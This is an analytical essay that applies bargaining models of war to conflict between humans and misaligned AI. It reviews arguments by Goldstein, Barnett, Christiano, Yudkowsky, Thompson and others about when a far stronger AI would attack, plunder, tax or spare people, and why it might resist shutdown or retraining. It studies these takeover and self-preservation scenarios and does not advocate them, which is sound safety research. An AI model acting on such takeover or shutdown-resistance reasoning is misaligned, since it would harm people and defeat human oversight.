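Fearon was writing about states. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the same model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around an opponent's choices, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He thinks the model fails for far stronger systems, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on ant-hills. The AI side wouldn't need its own government. It could be a swarm of copies, a very large AI company or a guerrilla movement inside a weak state.

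Goldstein thinks information failures would be unusually likely in such a conflict. Armies usually have some idea of what an enemy can do because they have seen similar weapons used before, often by the same enemy. Nobody has fought an AI system. Its score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win, and its developers may not understand how it makes decisions or what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. The two sides might fight over data or control of the internet. Biological weapons might not harm the AI side, which could also make decisions far faster than any human commander.

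But uncertainty alone doesn't eliminate the bargaining range. If neither side knows who would win and each puts its chances at 50%, they can still agree to divide what they would be fighting over. Goldstein recognises this and gives reasons to expect the two sides to disagree about their chances. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same data in different ways. Humans may also assume that a machine could never be more than an obedient tool, put their own chance of winning at 100%, and see no point in negotiating. Bluffing is also easier when neither side can check the other's claims.

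The overconfidence argument seems the strongest of these because it assumes only an ordinary human failing. The claim about different ways of thinking is more doubtful. An AI system trained largely on human writing might reason about war much as human strategists do, and a system that reasoned better could account for human overconfidence when predicting what humans would offer.

He also expects large power shifts. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power. That trend alone would shift power slowly enough for bargaining to handle. But some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems that help design their successors might speed up their own improvement. A human government that expected such a jump would be in B's position in the ten-period example, and might attack early. The AI side could foresee this and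 attack even earlier.

Some things the two sides would want to bargain over are themselves sources of power. For example, an AI system becomes weaker if humans can switch it off and stronger if it is allowed to improve itself. Goldstein compares this to two countries bargaining over high ground, and sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement shifts some power.

He may be too pessimistic about that. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two sides can escape Ethelred's trap through a series of small transfers if power rises smoothly with resources and each side can commit itself for a short time. An AI system might accept slow, supervised improvement under the same conditions. But the method would fail if one small upgrade could suddenly make the system much more powerful.

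### Limits on war

Goldstein's third worry is that a war would be hard to limit once it began. He uses a small game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both sides do best if both choose limited war, but a side should choose it only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

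Thomas Schelling showed that people often solve problems like this without talking, using what he called focal points. If players win a prize by all naming the same positive number, most say 1. Any number would work equally well, but everyone expects everyone else to think of 1. Schelling thought armies limit wars in the same way, by stopping at a river or a coastline, or by not using gas or nuclear weapons. A rule such as "only a few nuclear weapons" would be much harder to keep, because there is no obvious place to stop after the first.

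Schelling added that a limit works best when it applies to both sides. An army that spares enemy cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in return. Their data centres may be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill people. Distance, which has often helped keep hostile countries apart, would not protect either side much from an enemy on the internet.

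But a shared limit can protect different things on each side. Humans might spare certain data centres if the AI side spared hospitals and power stations. Goldstein mentions a similar idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 suggested publishing price lists for attacks. For AI systems, a list might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers. That would deliberately create a focal point, though both sides would still have to believe in it.

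Goldstein's other proposals follow from the three problems:

- To reduce disagreement about strength, he suggests better tests of military abilities, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, war games, and systems that analyse evidence as humans do.
- To prevent sudden power shifts, he would limit how fast AI systems improve and stop them from improving one another.
- To make limits easier to agree on, he suggests separating civilian from military AI systems, giving some of them bodies, or even giving them a territory such as Antarctica.

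He also suggests more trade between humans and AI systems, which would require legal rights for the AIs. He further suggests including AIs in democratic institutions, since democracies rarely fight each other.

Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein wants AI systems to think like humans so that both sides can agree about the odds, but he also suggests building systems that think very differently from one another, so that they can't easily unite. Giving AI systems Antarctica would create a clear border, but it would also give them a base where they could grow stronger, which was the Finns' worry about the islands. The model best supports limiting the speed of improvement, because this acts directly on the sudden shift that makes war unavoidable. But the limit would have to apply to every developer, including those in rival countries, and they would face a commitment problem of their own.

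### Revealing plans and making binding promises

Humans are bad at proving what they intend. The hope that highly capable AI systems could avoid war rests largely on the possibility that they would be much better at it. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series of posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, discusses conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities. One post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, describes several ways AGIs might overcome the obstacles to a deal that Fearon identified.

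An AGI could make a copy of itself and let its opponent inspect the copy. The opponent could then see how strong the AGI was and whether it meant to keep its promises. If the copy also contained military secrets, each side could send a copy to a closed meeting, where the copies would study each other and report back only what was needed for a deal. Two AGIs could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. With tools like these, Japan could have proved its strength in 1904 without revealing its plans.

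When every side can prove its strength, they may all choose to do so. The strongest will do it to get better terms. Anyone who stays silent then looks weaker than the strongest, so the next strongest side has a reason to prove its strength too, and so on. This process can fail if proving strength also exposes a weakness. A side may then need conditional disclosure, in which it reveals the information only if the other side commits not to exploit it. Clifton reports that agents able to make both conditional disclosures and binding commitments always have an efficient outcome available, meaning that no other outcome would be better for all of them.

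Near-equals that prefer a deal may still fail to reach one. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect one another or design a trustworthy successor. A rival might also get ahead while an agent was building a more open successor. Even very advanced systems might be too complicated to check, if learning how willing one was to fight required simulations that used a lot of computing power. Partial progress could also make things worse, because an agent whose threats have become somewhat more believable may make more of them and then have to carry some out.

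Bargaining can also fail when every promise is binding. Schelling described two people haggling by post, each of whom knows the worst price the other would accept. Whoever makes a firm offer first wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. But a letter binds its writer on signing, before the other person receives it. If both write at once, they are committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale.

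In the bargaining model with even odds and *d* = 0.2, suppose each side can commit itself to demanding 0.55 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 0.5 each. If only one commits, it gets 0.55 and the other gets 0.45. If both commit, they fight and get 0.4 each. Committing is better for a side that thinks the other is less than 50% likely to commit. If both sides think this, they will go to war, even if each knows the other's strength and trusts it to keep its word.

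The obvious remedy is to make commitments conditional. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between advanced AI systems, describes agents that choose programs to bargain for them. A program can take the other side's program into account, for example by demanding everything if it can prove that the other program would give in, and otherwise accepting no less than half. Before choosing a program, an agent can commit to part of a strategy, such as never taking less than half, and decide the rest once it knows more.

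This flexibility creates new opportunities for manipulation. A rival can use its commitments to pressure an agent that sees them, so the agent may decide not to look. If Alice can't yet commit to the policy she wants, she might cut off communication until she can, so that Bob gains nothing by making a high demand in the meantime. Bob might do the same. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky.

His model assumes that the agents have no private information and that their commitments are fully credible, which removes both of the main causes of war that Fearon identified. The bargaining can still end in incompatible demands, because the agents may predict each other's commitments incorrectly. Intelligence may not help much with that, because what each agent is trying to predict depends on the other's prediction.

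Agents could also agree in advance what to do if their demands clash. For example, two agents could promise to start a new round of talks instead of fighting if they both demand 0.55, and perhaps a third round if that fails. Such a promise makes high demands safer, so more disputes would probably reach the later rounds, but this would do little harm if those rounds worked. Another proposal is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, which makes it treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its owners really value. If someone then carries out a threat against the surrogate goal, the damage is trivial.

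All of this assumes that the agents lose something by fighting. Clifton considers agents that place some value on harming their opponents. Suppose A and B each count the other's share as a loss half as large as their own gain. With even odds and *d* = 0.2, each now insists on about 0.47 instead of 0.4, so the bargaining range shrinks to a third of its former width, even if both reason perfectly. Training could produce such preferences by accident, for instance by rewarding AI systems for beating opponents instead of for doing well.

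Humans would also have trouble using most of these methods. Two AI systems might inspect copies of each other, but a human government cannot provide copies of its leaders. If people had good enough tools to understand an AI system, they could examine a copy of it and might learn whether to trust its promises. The AI system would still have to judge human promises much as states judge each other's now, by looking at past behaviour and at what the humans would gain by breaking them.

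## Whether a far stronger agent has reason to attack

The bargaining model also applies when one side is much stronger. Suppose A has a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy 1% of the pot. A expects 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the pot from fighting, so it will leave B at most 1.99%. B expects 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99% from fighting, so it won't accept less. Any deal that gives B between 0.99% and 1.99% of the pot is therefore better for both sides than a war.

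Such a deal would prevent the war, but B might not survive on it. The world economy produces roughly $14,000 per person per year. If people kept 0.99% of that, each would have about 38 cents a day, and 1.99% would give them 76 cents. But a far stronger AI might make the economy much bigger. If output grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times today's entire output. Land is harder to increase. One per cent of the Earth's land is about 180 square metres per person, while farms and pastures now take up about 6,000.

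The range is also so narrow that small problems can close it. When war would have destroyed a fifth of the pot, the two sides had to disagree about A's chances by more than 25 percentage points before they fought. Here a disagreement of just over one point is enough. If A puts its chance at 99% and B puts A's chance at 97%, A insists on at least 0.9801 and B will concede at most 0.9703. Making and enforcing a deal would also close the range if it used up 2% of the pot, because the remaining 0.98 is less than A expects from fighting.

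Goldstein leaves far stronger AI systems out of his analysis because the stronger side loses less from conflict as its advantage grows. At the limit, where A is certain to win and a war would destroy nothing, the model predicts only that B ends up with nothing, not whether A will attack.

### Barnett's comparison of attack and trade

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks that even an AI certain to defeat humanity would have a reason to attack only if attacking would get it more than living peacefully would. It could instead work, trade and own property under the law, get very rich, and buy whatever it wants. He therefore thinks that people who worry about an AI takeover usually ask the wrong question when they ask whether an AI could win.

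Barnett gives three reasons to expect that a far stronger agent wouldn't attack. War uses up resources that could have produced something. War can also fail, which matters a lot to an agent that dislikes risk. And beating a weak opponent takes few resources, but it achieves little because the opponent poses little threat. Barnett also doubts that any one AI, or any united group of them, would get far enough ahead to take over, but the three reasons don't depend on that doubt. He accepts that a takeover is possible, and put the chance of a catastrophic one in the next 50 years at maybe 10%.

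We can write his comparison as two expected values. Let the value of everything the AI could own without human help be 100. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning, *d* the fraction that a war would destroy, *s* the share the AI would get in peace, and *g* the amount that human work adds to the total. If a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one ends human work, attacking is worth 100 × *p* × (1 − *d*) and peace is worth *s* × (100 + *g*).

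| Chance of winning | Destroyed by war | AI's share in peace | Added by human work | Attack | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 85% | 5 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
| 99% | 1% | 85% | 5 | 98.0 | 89.3 |
| 99% | 1% | 97% | 5 | 98.0 | 101.9 |
| 99% | 1% | 97% | 0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

In the first row Barnett is right, and the AI does better by trading. In the second it has become much stronger, and attacking is better. In the third, trading is better again, because the AI would get nearly everything that way. In the last row human work no longer adds anything, and the AI attacks to get the remaining 3%.

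The table shows a gap in Barnett's third reason. An AI has little to fear from a weak opponent, but that opponent may still own a lot. In the peaceful future that Barnett describes, people begin with most of the world's capital and live off it in a comfortable retirement. The more capital they have to live on, the more an AI would gain by attacking them. With the odds in the lower three rows and no gains from human work, peace is better for the AI only if people own less than 2% of the total.

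Risk can give an AI a reason to attack or a reason not to. Suppose an AI can have 90 units of resources for certain if it stays peaceful, or attack with a 95% chance of ending up with 99 and a 5% chance of ending up with none. Attacking yields about 94 units on average, so an AI that cared only about the average would attack. Another AI might value resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. It would stay peaceful, because 0.95 × √99 ≈ 9.45 is less than √90 ≈ 9.49. But living among people may also be risky for it. If it thought they had a 5% chance of shutting it down, peace would be worth only 0.95 × 9.49 ≈ 9.01, and it would attack.

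### Four replies to Barnett

Barnett asked for criticism of this argument and received a lot of it. One critic said that we should compare the waste of a war with what the winner gains. An AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, would regard the damage from a war on Earth as negligible, even if it needed 50 years to rebuild. If it expected to use the Sun for five billion years, 50 years would be one part in 100 million of that time.

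Barnett answers that even if an AI would lose very little by fighting, it could gain even less, because an AI able to take over easily would also do extremely well by compromising. For example, an extremely skilled AI would earn extremely high wages. This argument works as long as people let the AI have nearly everything it could have taken. If they claimed a tenth of the solar system as its existing owners, the AI could gain that tenth by fighting.

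The same critic pointed out that people are an indirect threat as long as they can build new AI systems with different goals. So a far stronger AI might have a reason to stop our engineers even if it had nothing to fear from our armies. That is a good answer to the claim that weak opponents are harmless, but the AI could deal with the threat by taking away our advanced chips, which would be coercion without much killing. The threat also matters less if Barnett is right that the AI will have many rivals anyway.

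In a third reply, Lukas Finnveden argued that a misaligned AI's advantage might not last. Powerful AI systems could help researchers work out how to make other systems reliably share human goals, and people with such systems on their side would no longer be at a disadvantage. A misaligned AI that foresaw this would have to use its lead quickly. Another commenter added that such an AI might be just as worried about the next generation of misaligned systems, whose goals would differ from its own.

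This is the commitment problem again, but now the AI is the side about to become weaker. Suppose it would win 90% of the time today but only 10% of the time next year, and a war would destroy a tenth of the pot. Attacking today is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the pot to the AI. Next year, people could expect 0.81 from a war, so they would leave the AI at most 0.19. The AI will therefore attack today unless people hand over at least 0.81 in a form they can't take back.

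Barnett objected that Finnveden treated misaligned systems as a single group opposed to humanity, when they would probably compete with each other as well as with us. But he agreed that the problem was real, and said that the other arguments for a sudden, violent takeover were significantly weaker. He proposed institutions flexible enough for AI systems to argue for legal rights and get them, so that those with a bad deal would have an alternative to a coup.

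Finnveden doubted institutions could change fast enough. If AI systems could own property but had no say in politics, and came to own more than 95% of all capital within a few years, governments might well tax most of it away. Including them in politics would probably mean giving up the principle of one person, one vote. He also thought it would be hard for AI systems to negotiate such a deal openly while keeping the option of a surprise attack.

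The last reply is that those with the power to take things often do. Wei Dai, whose exchange with Barnett partly inspired Goldstein's paper, expects people to end up consuming a lot and producing very little. He notes that other groups have often killed or dispossessed people in that position, as happened to landlords after communist revolutions. Someone else asked whether Barnett's argument would have predicted what Europeans did in Africa and the Americas.

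Barnett replied that colonial wars were fought between separate societies with separate legal systems, whereas AI systems will develop within our society and inherit its laws. He also doubts that colonising Africa made Europeans much richer. Elsewhere he has pointed out that retired people and small countries mostly keep their property, though they couldn't defend it by force.

The landlords' case counts against this answer, because they lived under the same laws as the people who dispossessed them. Retired people aren't a very close comparison either, since they vote and can call the police. Barnett may still be right that laws would protect us, but then the AI would refrain from attacking because something stopped it or because it respected the law, not because attacking weak people is wasteful.

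### What people could sell to a far stronger AI

Barnett's case is stronger if people have something that an AI wants to buy. A common objection is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, argues that this is because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. Grace thinks ants could do useful things for us, such as cleaning pipes, repairing small cracks or leaving our kitchens, and that we can't get most of these by force. We could only kill the ants and take their crumbs.

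She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. She guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can carry off roughly 70 grams of a carcass a day, and she estimates that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. So the ants could keep its floor clean for about $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

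An AI could talk to us, so the communication barrier wouldn't apply. But Grace accepts that ants can do many things we can't, and that people may eventually have no skills that AI systems lack. Even then, she argues, an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger side the trouble of killing it. That may be true, but it isn't very comforting, because this is a trade only because one side can kill the other, and the definitions used here count it as coercion.

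Economists have a better argument for trade with the weak, the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 machine parts or carry out 100 inspections, while a person can make one part or carry out ten inspections. Each inspection the AI does itself means one part fewer, so it gains by giving the person half a part per inspection and spending its own time on parts. In an eight-hour day the person does 80 inspections and gets 40 parts, instead of the eight they could have made. The AI gives up those 40 parts but can make 80 more in the time it saves, so it gains 40 too.

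But the person has to eat. Suppose their food comes from a plot of land that could instead hold solar panels, which would power the AI for one extra hour a day. The plot is then worth 100 parts a day to the AI. The AI would never pay more than one part for an inspection, so the person could earn at most 80 parts a day. If the person rents the plot, the AI can outbid them for it.

If the person owns the plot, they could rent it to the AI and buy food with the income. An AI strong enough to take the plot without paying would gain 100 parts a day from the land but lose the 40 it gained from trading with the person. It would be 60 parts a day better off, minus whatever it lost in seizing the plot.

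| AI's output per hour | Daily gain to the AI from trading with the person | Daily gain to the AI from taking the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 parts or 30 inspections | 40 | 30 |
| 100 parts or 100 inspections | 40 | 100 |
| 200 parts or 200 inspections | 40 | 200 |

With the weakest AI, both sides do well from trade, and the person can afford the land. As the AI improves, the land becomes more valuable to it but the person's work doesn't. This assumes the AI improves equally at both jobs. If it could make 200 parts an hour but still do only 100 inspections, each inspection would be worth up to two parts, and the person could earn up to 160 parts. Ricardo's law holds in every row of the table. It guarantees that the two can gain from trading, but not that the person will earn enough to live on or that the AI would lose by robbing the person.

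In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) makes the same point with a historical example. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than anything its inhabitants could make on it. Yudkowsky says that Ricardo's arithmetic depends on the assumption that everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but their work no longer always paid for their hay. In *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, the blogger charlesd353 notes that people still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before.

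Barnett himself agrees about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he models output as

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ,

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, *A* is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI systems multiply both labour and capital by 1,000 while land and technology stay the same. Output then rises about 500-fold but wages fall by half, because a thousand times as many workers share the same land.

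Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But he expects technology to reach physical limits eventually, while AI workers, who don't need food, could keep working for less than any human could survive on. He guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what people need to live, and a two in three chance that this will happen within 100. So his hope for people rests mainly on what they own, and also on benefits such as government welfare.

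*AGI & War* argues that attacks would become more attractive if machines did nearly all the work. The post responds to the economist Garett Jones, who had suggested that a superintelligence might leave us alone because powerful countries today mostly leave weak ones alone. It agrees that this restraint makes sense at present. Most of a country's income comes from its people's work, and people are hard to control, so the United States would gain little by occupying Mexico and would lose a valuable trading partner. But with machines doing the work, most of the income would come from land, minerals and equipment, and an invader could take those and install its own machines.

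This applies to countries as well as to AI systems, so a government with obedient machines might find conquest more tempting than it does now. It also makes today's peaceful trade between strong and weak countries less reassuring, because much of that peace may depend on human work being valuable.

### Death as a side effect

A far stronger AI could also kill people without meaning to. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It could use the energy in plants and animals. From rough memory, he says that burning all the living things on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day.

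Soares argues that an AI would have reason to use the Earth's energy even though space contains vastly more, because it could mine asteroids and collect the Sun's energy while also using the Earth. It gains from using the Earth whenever the energy there exceeds the energy needed to collect it. If it puts a shell around the Sun, everyone will freeze even if it never touches the Earth.

Soares adds that an AI with no feelings about people would still have reasons to get rid of them. People might build a rival superintelligence, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent it. Even if people had something to trade, a capable enough AI could use their atoms to build a better trading partner.

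Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain, which he guessed was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thinks sparing people would mainly delay the AI. Building up industry as fast as possible would ruin the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for the AI to spare them. People spend far more than a trillionth of their income, about $100 a year for the whole world, on protecting nature and on honouring gods they doubt exist.

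Yudkowsky's post defends the other side with a comparison. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to someone who would like it, but we don't expect him to do so unless he wants to.

These arguments are compatible. If sparing people takes a fraction *c* of the AI's resources, and the AI values their survival as much as a fraction *v* of those resources, it spares them when *v* is greater than *c*. Christiano argues that *c* is tiny, and Yudkowsky argues that a tiny *c* doesn't help if *v* is zero. So they disagree about whether an AI that people failed to align would still care about them a little. Christiano thinks it easily might, since preferences form in messy ways and people would have been important early in its development. Soares thinks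 it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but suspects that it would replace us with a version it liked better.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated how likely these possibilities are in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), and he describes his estimates as very speculative. Assuming misaligned AI systems have taken over, he thinks there is about an 85% chance they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. After adding other causes of death, including the takeover itself, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. One commenter gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI would care at all.

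A small motive to spare people might not protect them much, either. Greenblatt notes an AI could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, or scan their brains and keep only digital copies, which might take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

An impatient AI could also lose much more by sparing people. If an AI expects to use the universe for billions of years and values every year equally, a month's delay is trivial. But if it discounts the future by 5% a year, as an investor might, it loses about 0.4% of everything it values by waiting a month. That is millions of times more than one part in a billion, so a slight fondness for people would no longer be enough for it to spare them. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less reason to take over, because many of the benefits would come late, and that it would be more willing to accept a deal.

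Competition between AI systems has a similar effect. If several are racing to claim resources, one that pauses for even a few days may lose a large share to the others. Christiano thinks this competition is the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover. He also thinks AI systems that barely have the power to take over are especially dangerous, because they may have to carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them to be sure of staying in control. A much stronger system could make itself safe from us using less than a trillionth of its resources. So a more capable AI might kill fewer people in taking over, even though it would be more likely to succeed.

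## What could restrain the stronger side

If an AI could get more from people's land than from trading with them, trade wouldn't stop it from taking the land. But weak people have sometimes lived for centuries under rulers they couldn't defeat. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) uses four short games to examine what might protect people from a far stronger AI. In these games, people own zinc, which the AI wants for making paperclips, and the AI puts no weight on human welfare. The people's position gets worse with each game.

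### Punishment and rivals

At first, people have a government that can punish the AI. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either let the theft go or take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine, a limit on electricity or the loss of internet access. Suppose buying is worth 30 to the AI, unpunished theft is worth 100, and punished theft is worth −50. The AI will then buy the zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing it.

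People also lose something when they punish the AI. If a theft loses them 80, they will punish it when doing so loses them 60, but not when it loses them 100, and in that case the AI will steal. Thompson concludes that even a misaligned AI would obey the law when the penalty is credible, because buying zinc would then be the cheapest way to get it.

This assumes that people always find out who stole the zinc. With the same numbers, an AI would steal if it thought it had more than about a 53% chance of escaping punishment, and a more capable AI would probably be harder to catch. Harsher penalties can make up for this, but only while people are still able to punish the AI. If a punished theft were worth −500, a 12% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it.

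Thompson then supposes that the AI can evade any penalty but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. People who lose everything can move to a rival that takes less, and some of the zinc production moves with them. The AI may therefore do better by taking a moderate amount every year, so that people have a reason to stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

People's ability to leave can restrain the stronger side only if they have somewhere better to go and a way to get there. More than two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, and the government responded by building a wall. A far stronger AI could block departures more effectively. Rival AIs might also agree not to take in each other's people. And people can't take farmland or mines with them, so an AI that mainly wanted those might prefer that they leave.

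### Taxing instead of plundering

If people can't leave, a single AI controls everything they make. In 1993, the economist Mancur Olson explained why a ruler in this position might take less than everything. Many Chinese villagers in the 1920s preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to raids by roving bandits. In Olson's account, a roving bandit takes everything because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A warlord, or "stationary bandit", has the district to himself, so he leaves people enough to plant next year's crop, which he can tax too. He may also protect them from other robbers.

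Thompson applies this to an AI without rivals. Let *S* be what the AI gets by seizing everything at once, and *s* be what it can take in each later year, when people have less to work with and less reason to work. Let *T* be what it can take each year by taxing instead. In this section, *d* is the yearly discount factor, not the fraction that a war destroys.

1. Taxing forever is worth *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + …, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*).
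2. Seizing everything is worth *S* + *ds* + *d*²*s* + …, which adds up to *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).
3. The AI taxes if *T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives *d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 10, the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.78. This condition isn't demanding, since an AI could value next year's income at only four fifths of this year's and still leave people enough to keep working.

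But if the AI can run the seized mines and power stations itself and gets 40 a year from them, the condition becomes 60*d* ≥ 70, which no discount factor below 1 can meet.

| Discount factor | Taxing | Seizing, if *s* = 10 | Seizing, if *s* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 123 | 193 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 190 | 460 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 | 4,060 |

In the last column, a more patient AI has even more to gain from plunder. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that *T* is always larger than *s*. He says that full plunder happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But when *s* is larger than *T*, full plunder doesn't require the AI to be impatient.

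So people are safe from plunder only while they are worth taxing. Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep them worth taxing, but as the plot of land example showed, it doesn't guarantee their work is worth more to an AI than their land. The more capable the AI, the more it can probably do with what it seizes. If *S* and *T* stayed the same, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would prefer seizing to taxing once *s* passed about 26.

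Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, but it might still expect to lose its position. An AI that thought it had a 25% chance each year of being overthrown would have a discount factor of at most 0.75, and with *s* = 10 it would plunder. Olson made much the same argument about insecure dictators.

A secure ruler may still harm his territory if he is in a hurry to profit from it, although Olson's reasoning implies that he should look after it. Leopold II of Belgium was sole ruler of the Congo from 1885 to 1908. His agents took hostages to make villagers collect wild rubber, and millions of people probably died. Rubber plantations in Asia were about to bring the price down, which gave Leopold a reason to collect as much as he could before then.

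Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the near future, because such systems would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that became powerful would plunder people instead of taxing them. He is right about an AI that already has power, but a short-sighted AI would also be less likely to spend years acquiring it.

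Taxing of this kind is still coercion. The AI never pays for zinc, because taxing always gets it more than buying would. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery. A patient slave owner would provide food, medicine and education if doing so raised output enough, but would have no such reason to look after anyone too old or ill to work.

He also suggests that the AI might limit its own power. Rulers have sometimes promised not to raise taxes above a fixed level so that people would invest more. If a similar promise increased production enough to raise the AI's yearly take from 30 to 35, the AI would benefit from making it. But nobody could force the AI to keep its word, so the promise would protect people only while keeping it was profitable.

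### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest game, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. He borrows a solution from the economist Peter Leeson, who studied precolonial west central Africa. Armed middlemen travelled inland to get goods such as ivory and rubber from villagers who couldn't defend themselves. The villagers kept so little in stock that robbing them was hardly worth the trouble. A middleman who wanted more had to pay in advance and come back later.

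Thompson's people can likewise produce a surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they don't, the AI can take what little they have, look elsewhere, or pay now for zinc delivered later. Suppose taking what they have is worth 5 to the AI, looking elsewhere is worth 20, and a purchase is worth 30 on delivery. If waiting reduces the purchase's value by a tenth, to 27, paying in advance is still the best option, so the AI pays. It would do so with any discount factor above two thirds.

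Keeping little in stock protects only what people haven't made yet. It wouldn't protect land, power stations or computers from an AI that wants them, because these already exist. People in large cities also depend on stored food and complicated supply chains, so they couldn't live with as little in stock as Leeson's villagers did.

Thompson says that an AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, but slave owners have long forced people to produce things that didn't exist yet. The middlemen couldn't stay to supervise the work, but an AI that stayed could threaten people until they produced a surplus. It could also take back its payment after delivery, unless it had paid with knowledge, such as the formula for a vaccine.

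Thompson thinks that if an AI needed nothing from people but harmed them as a side effect, for instance by polluting the air, people might pay it to stop. He argues that the worse the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But they could pay only if they had something the AI wanted.

### Rights for AI systems

Thompson's last three games are about an AI that people can't stop. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that could put up a serious fight but might lose. They argue that current law would push both sides towards a fight.

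The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't pursue its current goals after the company switches it off or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable the police and the government, because they would support the owner.

Salib and Goldstein give the two sides these payoffs, where an attack by humans could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it:

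| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration and accept that other assumptions would lead to other games. If the two sides depended on each other so much that attacking a peaceful opponent was worth only 2,500, neither would want to attack unless it feared that the other would.

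Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a legal right not to be deleted helps only if there is enough to divide. People could still make the AI work for them, and the two sides would have 5,000 to divide. The AI would need more than the 1,000 it gets from a mutual fight, and people would need more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. People could keep 3,500 of the 5,000 and let the AI have 1,500, but no split of 3,999 would satisfy both sides.

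The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI broke it and won.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their example, each side gains 3 from a trade that both honour. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

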